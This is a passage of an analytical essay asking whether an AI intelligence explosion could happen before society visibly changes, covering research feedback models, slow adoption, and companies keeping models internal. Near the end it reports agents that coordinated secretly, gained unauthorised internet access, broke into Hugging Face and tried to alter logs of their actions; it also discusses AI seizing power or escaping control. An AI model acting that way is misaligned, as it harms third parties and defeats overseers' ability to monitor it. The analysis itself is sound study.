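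The speedup depends largely on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI might get better at it. But much past progress in software has come from methods that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in an extreme version of this, better algorithms stop helping once computation stops growing, because no training run is large enough to benefit from them. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they had ever larger computers, and that a workforce with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that suit small runs. Nobody has tested this with the kind of workforce the model describes.

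### Data and the tasks that AI can't yet do

AI models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and the supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. People will also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers now avoid these limits by having a model attempt many problems and learn from its successful attempts. AI research suits this method unusually well because a computer can check whether a change made training faster, whereas checking a result in biology may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

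This makes a software loop easier to start, but it may also limit the skills it produces. A system could become superhuman at everything a computer can check and remain mediocre at other work, such as running a hospital.

Some parts of research may be hard to automate. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the gain from AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the last tenth, research would go ten times as fast. Making the AI better at its nine tenths would not speed up research any further.

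Cunningham and colleagues think that uneven automation will probably produce growth spurts. AI might quickly improve one part of the training process until another part becomes the obstacle. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed. They cite a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, but they kept finding improvements. The agents' results come from a single run in mid-2026, so they are more useful for illustrating how automated research could stall than for measuring what newer systems can do.

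Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about such bottlenecks. In their model, several fields of research make one another more productive, and a growing economy pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if together these two effects outweigh diminishing returns, and a bottleneck does not prevent this as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated, along with 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The simulation cannot show whether automation will be quick enough, because nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

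It does show that the loop could explode with only a little automation elsewhere. But economic growth drives part of the acceleration, and an explosion that needs a booming economy to fund it will not be silent.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

The models above mostly describe what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities: the effect of extra research on software efficiency, of software efficiency on AI capability, and of AI capability on research. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

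They put the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year in the data they used. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

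The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, the gain would be about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point has been growing.

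Their conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity, though. They also list a 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of building a model. Using that figure instead of the threefold one, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop might already be above it. I would not conclude that it is, since the 9 per cent rests on such a generous survey answer, but the calculation gives little assurance that the threshold is far away.

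Two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discussed the results in a note for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They think an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, including shortages of data or chips. But they do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How short can each round get?

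Automated AI researchers might think a thousand times faster than people and still have to wait three months or more for a new leading model to finish training. They could shorten the wait by making training more efficient, or avoid it by improving an existing model. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence of how much either approach can help.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that, when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly progress can build on itself. In its model, AI self-improvement could become self-sustaining across the industry even if it isn't within any single company, provided companies share their improvements. A company that keeps its methods secret would lose that advantage.

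Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, works out the consequences of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He writes the standard model as dA/dt = kA^r, where r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. In the previous sections, r meant λ/β. Both come to 1.39 in the worked example, but only because β is so close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, Ord's r would be 1.3 and the other would be 2.

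In the standard model, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date, so its curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. Suppose instead that dA/dt = A log A, which could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. A then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and each step takes the same amount of time.

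Improvements arrive in rounds rather than continuously, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so A cannot become infinite by then. A vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. If the first round takes half a year, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into one year, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only the same fixed amount. Since no real training process can take zero time, Ord concludes that the more likely kind of explosion is faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote.

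This makes only a small difference to the silent path. Suppose AI researchers improve only when a new training run finishes, once every three months, and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same. The curve of progress no longer becomes vertical, but progress still becomes ten times as fast after about 18 to 21 months instead of 17, which gives society only a few more months.

The size of the gain in each round matters much more. By the end of that calculation, a single three-month run has to make software eight to ten times better. If each run could only double its quality, software would improve 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the example's starting pace, which would be fast but not an explosion. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would follow roughly this path, accelerating as AI shortens each round, then growing exponentially at a steady rate faster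 than people could manage, and finally slowing as the improvements run out. The steady rate could still be very high. If it brought ten years of progress every year, it would pose most of the dangers of an explosion.

### How much time other people would have

In the worked example, software becomes about 500 times better in the 17 months after AI becomes able to do all of AI research. By Forethought's rule of thumb, a thousandfold gain roughly equals the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so this is nearly one such jump. Under the equation, a second jump takes about five weeks, though with three-month training runs it might take up to half a year. If r is about 1.4 and the frictions are mild, society would have perhaps one and a half to two and a half years between the full automation of AI research and AI that is two such jumps more advanced.

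That is shorter than one term of most parliaments. With the lower returns in the earlier example (λ = 0.7, β = 1), even the first 500-fold gain takes about nine years, which is long enough for many organisations to rebuild themselves around AI.

Two jumps may not be enough for superintelligence. Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. A hundred million copies of a good researcher could do an enormous amount of work, but no one has yet shown that they would work out how to build a system far more capable than any of them. Ord treats the model as a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent.

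Society also starts adapting before research is fully automated. AI that can do half of a researcher's job can probably do a good deal of other office work, and we can't infer from the two years at the end how long that earlier stage will last. If that stage lasts five years, people will have seven years in all to change how they work and govern.

The earlier stage could pass quietly if AI became good at improving AI while it was still poor at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones speed up further AI research, so that research could accelerate while economic growth stayed the same. But a system that excels only at making algorithms more efficient is not a superintelligence. For the explosion to be silent, AI has to stay narrow until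 AI research is moving fast, and then become broad within a year or two. In one example Cunningham and colleagues give, a narrow system optimizing only for test scores might discover a way for AI to learn new skills from very little data while it is in use.

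## Whether weaker AI would transform the economy first

A fast research loop could produce an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily a silent one. The silent path differs from the turbocharged economy mainly in how little employers, ministries and households have done with weaker AI by the time the explosion begins. Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI would transform the world first, which assumes that customers could put such a system to work in the time available. Economic historians have found that putting earlier technologies to work sometimes took decades.

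### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

The standard case comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David. Robert Solow, another economist, had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that someone in 1900 could have been just as puzzled about electricity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) gives David's figures. Twenty years after the light bulb was invented, 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

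The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first electric factories kept nearly all of this equipment. A Connecticut textile mill in 1895, for example, had motors in the basement near the old steam engines, belted to the same shafts. One of those motors drove 1,200 looms.

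The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But most owners already had a working steam plant, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) concludes that replacing it was not profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, and it took a generation of architects and electrical engineers to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places.

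The gains were large when they arrived. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 per cent over the next ten years. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. Motors were only part of the cause. David and Wright attribute much of the growth to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. By the early 1920s, industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade before, so firms had a strong reason to reorganise.

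AI needs data centres, but the firms that use it do not have to rebuild their premises, so the cost of scrapping a steam plant is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. David saw a different obstacle for computers, which is that office procedures do not wear out as steam engines do. A factory owner whose engine wears out has an occasion to rethink the factory, but an insurance company can go on passing claims from desk to desk in the same way for as long as it stays in business.

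### Investment that the statistics miss

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) extends this account to general purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. A firm that adopts one has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and learn from experience what works. This work is an investment, just as buying a machine is, but it hardly appears in company accounts or national statistics.

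The omission distorts measured productivity. Economists usually calculate the growth of total factor productivity as what is left of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose a firm of 100 people sells services worth $10 million a year, and 20 of them spend a year rebuilding its work around AI. Sales fall to $8 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity falls by a fifth. But if the new procedures are worth $2 million, the firm's actual output hasn't changed. The next year, all 100 go back to serving customers and sales reach $11 million. Measured productivity is now 10 per cent above where it started, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the new procedures, which were never recorded as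 an asset. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity dips below zero and then rises above it, in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than it has visibly invested, they attribute the difference to investment that the accounts missed. After adjusting for assets connected with computer hardware and software, they find that US productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. They judged the effects of AI at that time to be small but growing. The method depends on investors being roughly right about what firms are worth, which is a risky assumption during a boom.

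The productivity J-curve supports the case for a silent path by explaining why useful AI might take years to change how firms work. It also makes it harder to tell whether AI has already changed society. If half of a country's office workers are reorganising their jobs around AI, the country has already changed a good deal, even though its productivity figures may look worse than before.

### Half an argument for the silent path

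In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. In slides on the same work, Narayanan divides the route from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt these products early, and much later everyone else adapts to what has become possible. Narayanan stresses the wide gap between a model and a product, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

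*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the normal-technology thesis as a claim about a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. It argues that benefits and risks come when people deploy a system, so society has many opportunities to shape them. It says this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, which it calls a hypothetical development.

The case for a silent intelligence explosion requires accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how slowly hospitals and banks adopt AI while rejecting their account of where AI itself is heading. They argue against seeing AI as a highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent entity, and they expect gradual change with no explosion at the end.

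AI could spread slowly through the economy and still undergo a fast intelligence explosion, but only if it can acquire most of its abilities inside data centres, from tasks that a computer can check, and then use them elsewhere with little practice. If AI could learn to run a hospital only by working in hospitals for years, adoption would be slow, but so would progress towards an AI that is better than people at almost everything.

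The claim about deployment is also more convincing for weak systems than for very strong ones. A hospital can prevent a diagnostic program from having any effect there by refusing to buy it, but a superintelligence that had escaped its developer's control would not need anyone to buy it. This condition of the silent path is about the weaker systems that come first, though, and for those the long chain is a good reason to expect delay.

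### The case for broad automation first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect successive waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion about AI before it can take over research and development (R&D). They think AI will take over jobs incrementally over several years or even decades, and that most people will notice. Forethought cites their work as a case for roughly the turbocharged economy.

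They first argue that little economic growth comes from formal research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Private and public R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth together. About half came from giving workers more capital. Much of the rest came from sources such as better management, practice and the spread of know-how.

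Erdil and Barnett think that automating ordinary work would be worth more than automating R&D. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, which is probably five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in R&D. Even if they credit R&D with all growth in total factor productivity, its effect is only about half that of labour. Much of the gain from a firm's research also goes to its competitors and customers, which weakens its incentive to use AI for research.

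They also argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks that a US government-sponsored occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other four in the top five included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. When they had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations, it also classed much of the work as needing physical presence or complex computer use. To do all of this, an AI would have to operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on course. They argue that by the time AI could do that, it would already have automated a broad range of more routine jobs.

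These two arguments weaken the case for the silent path less than they seem to. AI research could be a tiny part of the economy and still be the first part that AI takes over, so where most of the value lies doesn't determine what happens first. The task list comes from medicine, where scientists work with tissue and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers spend nearly all their time at computers. The point about physical work therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI research, though the point about long projects and coordination does.

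Erdil and Barnett's remaining, more serious argument is about AI research itself. They had earlier given a software-only singularity about even odds if progress depended only on researchers' effort. But they think it also depends on experiments, and that a fixed supply of chips would soon limit progress however many AI researchers there were. As a guide, they use American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that with a value that low, the feedback loop would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

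A short calculation shows how strong that limit is. In the standard equation for combining two inputs, if the supply of chips is fixed and the number of researchers grows without limit, the pace of research can rise by at most a factor of

(share of research that depends on chips)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.7 and a starting share of one half, the limit is about 5. A year's progress would then take ten or eleven weeks at best, however many AI researchers a company had. If the chips' share were 0.3, the limit would be about 17, which is enough for an explosion by most standards. And if σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit at all. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI research fall on both sides of 1, and a figure for factories cannot settle the matter.

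If an intelligence explosion requires many more chips, it is less likely to be silent, because AI could not greatly speed up chip production without visibly changing the economy first.

### Ways around slow adoption

Forethought accepts that diffusion causes real delays but gives several reasons why uptake could still be quick. A new use of AI can reach people through software they already have. Email services built in spam filters, for example, so users didn't have to adopt them separately. AI assistants could shorten the delay further, since people may increasingly let them choose which tools to use and they can handle much of the switching. A bank that would take two years to compare suppliers and move its records might need only a few months if software agents did most of the work.

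Some uses of AI also need very few users to affect many people. Automated forecasts, for example, might be consulted only by journalists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in some of the world's most important software. This changed the security of systems on which huge numbers of people depend, though few of them had ever used the model. Fixing the weaknesses then became the slow part of defending those systems, because many separate organisations have to do it.

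Forethought also warns against trusting intuition about speed. A technology can look like a toy until it passes a threshold of cost or reliability, and then seem to be everywhere. Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation all went from niche to very widespread in less than ten years. Even enthusiasts can misjudge this. A 1991 essay in favour of hypertext publishing, the idea behind the web, argued that it could be valuable even if only a tiny fraction of the population used it, and said it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do.

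These examples suggest that new technologies don't always spread as slowly as factory electrification did, but they don't show that society can adapt within a year or two. If AI agents spread as smartphones did, they could still be far from universal five years after they first became useful. Whether the explosion is silent would then depend on how early that spread begins. Forethought thinks that today's AI systems are already close to being able to power important transformations. If so, an explosion would have to come soon to be silent.

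### AI companies as the first adopters

The best reply to Erdil and Barnett is that AI research is unusually easy to automate. Chan and colleagues think it may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and offers many clear measures of success. AI companies also have unmatched data on their own working methods, and automating their research would give them a large advantage over competitors.

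The point about competition also weakens the claim that firms gain too little from research to use AI for it. A drug company's discovery may mostly benefit other people, but an AI company that finds a better training method can use it on its next model within months, without waiting for a patent, a regulator or a customer. Competitors may copy the method later, but a lead of a few months can be very valuable in this industry.

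A silent explosion could happen even if AI research is no easier to automate than other work. Suppose a single new model can do the jobs of AI researchers, accountants and tax inspectors equally well on the day it finishes training. The company that built it can put a million copies to work on research the next morning. An accounting firm has to test it, ask its insurers who is responsible for mistakes, connect it to clients' records and decide what to do with its junior staff. A tax authority may need a new law. Erdil and Barnett say that once AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will be feasible to automate most other jobs. That may be true, but employers may not automate those jobs as soon as it is feasible.

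Adoption can be fast in a company that owns the model. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude's share of the code added to the company's products and systems rose from low single digits in early 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Assuming a 3 per cent start and the usual S-shaped curve, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about fourteen months. This is one company and one kind of work, and writing code is only part of research, but few other employers have changed so much of their work so quickly.

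Even there, once Claude was writing most of the code, human checking soon became the new bottleneck. Anthropic relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. It expects the same to hold for society even if AI research became fully automatic. No amount of intelligence can bring an election forward or show what a drug does over decades of use. Anthropic concludes that such bottlenecks will still determine how fast most people feel the world changing.

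That remark supports the silent path in one respect. If hospitals, courts and factories change slowly even when AI is improving very fast, they will hardly have changed in the short period between useful AI and superintelligence. But Anthropic also expects that the world would change greatly even if AI stopped improving, because customers still make so little use of the models they already have. It gives the example of a company with 100 employees that can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. Given enough years, the systems of 2026 could visibly change society.

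### Decisive events before growth

Much of this debate measures change by economic output, as in Christiano's test of whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, objected to this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). GDP, or gross domestic product, is the standard measure of a country's output. Kokotajlo argues that people trying to influence the outcome should care most about the point of no return, after which they can do little to change it. That point could come before growth speeds up at all.

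He reasons that the abilities an AI would need to take control differ from those that raise output. An AI that could break into military networks, persuade officials or plan better than any general could decide who holds power while most shops and factories went on as usual. Growth would come later, if at all. Similarly, the atomic bomb changed the military balance in August 1945 but had almost no direct effect on what the world's farms and factories produced that year.

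Automated AI research would also be nearly invisible in GDP at first. Suppose AI replaced 5,000 researchers who each cost a million dollars a year. Those researchers' work would account for $5 billion, or about one six-thousandth of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself by what it costs, so if the AI did a thousand times as much research for the same money, the recorded value would barely change.

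A possible reply is Christiano's argument that an AI strong enough to seize power would have had weaker predecessors that many people paid to use. Kokotajlo can accept that and still be right, because many people could pay for those predecessors without the whole economy growing much faster. His argument requires that the abilities needed to seize power arrive before broad automation has gone far. That is more plausible for hacking, which is digital and easy to test, than for running an army, which depends on soldiers, fuel and equipment.

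Kokotajlo's argument removes one objection to the silent path, since ordinary growth figures cannot show that a decisive event is far away. The earlier case of elections and courts that depend on AI showed that growth can also stay ordinary while AI visibly changes society. Kokotajlo suggested tracking other signs, such as whether people take the risk seriously, how many groups are in the race, whether accidents have given any warning and how strange the world has become.

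### A race between capability and adoption

The disagreement comes down to two speeds, and a simple model shows how much they matter. **This is an illustration, not a forecast.** It assumes that the share of organisations making effective use of AI follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

share after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + 19 × e^(−kt))

The 19 makes the share start at 5 per cent. The constant k sets the speed of adoption and equals 4.39 divided by the number of years adoption takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The first row of the table shows the share after 17 months, the time between full automation of AI research and tenfold faster progress in the earlier worked example. The second row shows the share after five years.

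| Time from the start | Climb from 10% to 90% takes ten years | Climb takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | about 9% | about 30% |
| 5 years | about 32% | about 99% |

With the slower curve, only one in ten organisations is using AI effectively after 17 months, and most people would call that world largely unchanged. With the faster curve, nearly a third are, which is enough to affect employment and politics in most countries. After five years, the change is about a third complete with the slower curve and fully complete with the faster one.

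Both curves are fast by historical standards. Electric motors went from under 5 per cent of factory power in 1900 to just over half in 1919, a pace at which going from 10 to 90 per cent would take about thirty years. At that speed, adoption starting at 5 per cent would reach 6 per cent in 17 months and only about 10 per cent in five years.

The starting point matters as much as the speed of adoption. If 20 per cent of organisations already used AI effectively when the 17 months began, the two figures in the first row would be about 32 and 67 per cent. Adoption could also begin well before the 17 months, which start only when AI can do all of AI research. If it had started at 5 per cent five years before then, even the ten-year curve would reach 47 per cent by the end of the 17 months.

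k is constant in the model, but it would probably change as AI improved. Better agents could install themselves, learn a firm's procedures by watching its staff and do the kind of reorganising that made electrification so slow. A firm could then take on an AI worker much as it takes on a human one. But some firms might put off an expensive change because they expect a much better model in six months, and others might face new laws or strikes. An AI company might also move its chips from serving customers to research, and adoption could then stall or even reverse while capability rose fastest.

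The curve also counts every organisation equally and doesn't measure how deeply any of them has changed. A tenth of organisations could include every large bank and most ministries, or it could be mostly small firms that use AI to answer emails. Even a 5 per cent share could mean that AI had already visibly changed society, if it included the armed forces of the major powers.

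## How an intelligence explosion could stay hidden inside a company

If a company kept its best system for its own research, other firms would reorganise around older, weaker models without knowing how far behind those models were. Governments might also not know that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### From training run to release

A developer saves versions of a model, called snapshots, during training and tests them. Once a version is good enough to be useful, employees start working with it. A few outside customers may try it next, and the public usually gets access last. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that some of the most advanced systems will only ever be used inside the companies that develop them.

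The version of an AI model that employees use can differ a good deal from the one customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that AI companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, but an internal research system might read the company's private code, change experimental programs and start training runs. Employees can also keep training it on company data, connect it to other AI systems and split it into variants for different jobs. Unlike customers, employees don't need stable versions with release dates, so the company can gradually come to rely on an experimental version that never had a deployment date.

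When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Outsiders get none of this information about a model that only employees use. A software loop also needs few new inputs from outside, so suppliers would notice little. Stix and colleagues warn that an undetected intelligence explosion could let a company accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. They acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally, so their warning is based mainly on companies' incentives and not on any observed case.

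### What 25 researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked what they thought companies would do. They had invited 182 people. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five came from non-profits, a startup and large technology companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger found seven through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and referrals from earlier interviewees.

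Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, unseen by the public. Interviewees generally used "internal" to mean that customers and the public would have no access, though government agencies might.

Field and colleagues also asked more narrowly whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. The 17 may not all have expected purely internal use, since they could easily include people who expected a company to sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

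The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would help competitors. In 10 interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers cannot do research at the same time. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computation might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling the computation would be the better choice only if a customer paid about ten times what it cost. The fear that others would copy or misuse the model came up in 6 interviews.

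Interviewees also gave reasons why a company might not keep its AI to itself. The need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that sales are growing. Government intervention came up in seven interviews, and one researcher imagined a raid by the FBI. Six included differences in business model and culture, such as Meta's habit of publishing its models. Four included the value of specialised uses in other fields, which customers know much better than an AI company does. Three interviewees doubted that companies could keep such secrets for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal information and competitors make the same discoveries.

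One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, a technique known as distillation. Customers would get a better product every few months and adoption would continue, but outsiders would tend to underestimate how far ahead these companies were.

The shares are much less informative than the reasons. The sample was not random, only about one in seven of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues looked for people with contrary views. Only one author worked out the categories of reasons, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the interviews the same way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the sorting for the question about release. Even with a random sample of 20, a result of 50 per cent would be compatible with a true share from about 30 to 70 per cent.

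### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a useful test of these expectations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, employees first got general access to an early version on 24 February. Signs during training had suggested very strong abilities, so before giving employees access, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. This was the first time it had held such a review before internal use. At the time, the public knew nothing about the model, and Anthropic's latest published risk report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

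The news came out by accident 30 days later. Anthropic had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, Fortune reported on 26 March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). The draft described Mythos as by far the most powerful model the company had ever developed and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model.

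On 7 April, Anthropic published a detailed report on the abilities and safety of Mythos Preview, called a system card, and announced that it would not offer the model for general sale. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to partners who maintain important software, for defensive work. About 150 organisations had received it by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that the US government was among those with access.

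A comparable model went on general release on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model in two versions. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but an older model answered in its place when a question touched on certain dangerous topics, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the next version in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that government security teams in the United States could use Mythos 5.2 once the company had verified them.

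Mythos Preview partly fits what the 17 researchers expected. For 15 weeks, only Anthropic and the organisations it chose could use AI of this class. But the company said it restricted access because of the danger of cyberattacks, whereas the researchers talked more about competitors and scarce chips. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, because a company that wanted a research lead would benefit from the same restriction. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it started selling Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, once it considered its safeguards good enough.

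The case also shows how much outsiders have to take on trust. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than Anthropic's previous trend would have predicted, as might happen early in an intelligence explosion. Anthropic concluded that the extra gains came from something other than AI speeding up its research, and that the model could not yet compress two years of progress into one. It was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. Its evidence included performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and employees' opinions, which it called subjective. The public knew from the leak that the model existed, but nobody outside the company could check Anthropic's conclusion.

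A delay of 15 weeks would matter far more during an explosion. In the earlier worked example, software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, so the delay would give employees software about 1.7 times better than the public's. By the end of the example's 17 months, the same delay would make it about 18 times better. A company could therefore hide most of an acceleration just by testing its models for as long as it does now, without any new policy of secrecy.

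### What pushes models into the open

Anthropic's need for money affected what it did with its most capable models. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and customers objected to the price, among other things. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic estimated that typical work would cost 25 per cent less with the new version. A company that depends this much on customers can't stop serving them for long, but it can keep them with its second-best model, provided competitors have nothing better.

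Competitors usually do have a model that is nearly as good. In February, the same week that Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had trained specifically to find software flaws. When competitors are this close, a company that withholds a model for a year will probably lose business to one that doesn't. But the pressure to release would weaken if one company began to pull ahead because its AI was improving itself.

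Leaks were frequent enough in 2026 to make long secrecy look difficult. Five days after the Mythos story, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second accidental leak at the company. But the Mythos draft was in Anthropic's publishing system because the company was planning a launch, and a model that nobody intended to announce would have left no such draft. A discovery that makes training much faster might also be known at first only to a small research team, whereas hundreds of people may need to know about a new product.

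AI companies also like to show what they have, because impressive demonstrations help them raise money, win large customers and hire researchers. The leaked files included plans for a retreat where European chief executives would try unreleased Claude abilities. Anthropic then published a system card of more than 200 pages about a model that ordinary customers could not buy.

Occasionally an internal system has effects outside the company. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Outside investigators examined the incident, so the public learned a good deal about the agents' behaviour.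 If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

These pressures make it unlikely that a leading company could hide the existence of a much stronger model for years. It could far more easily spend several months hiding how fast its research was moving, and those months could be decisive in the last part of a software explosion.

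### What the law makes visible

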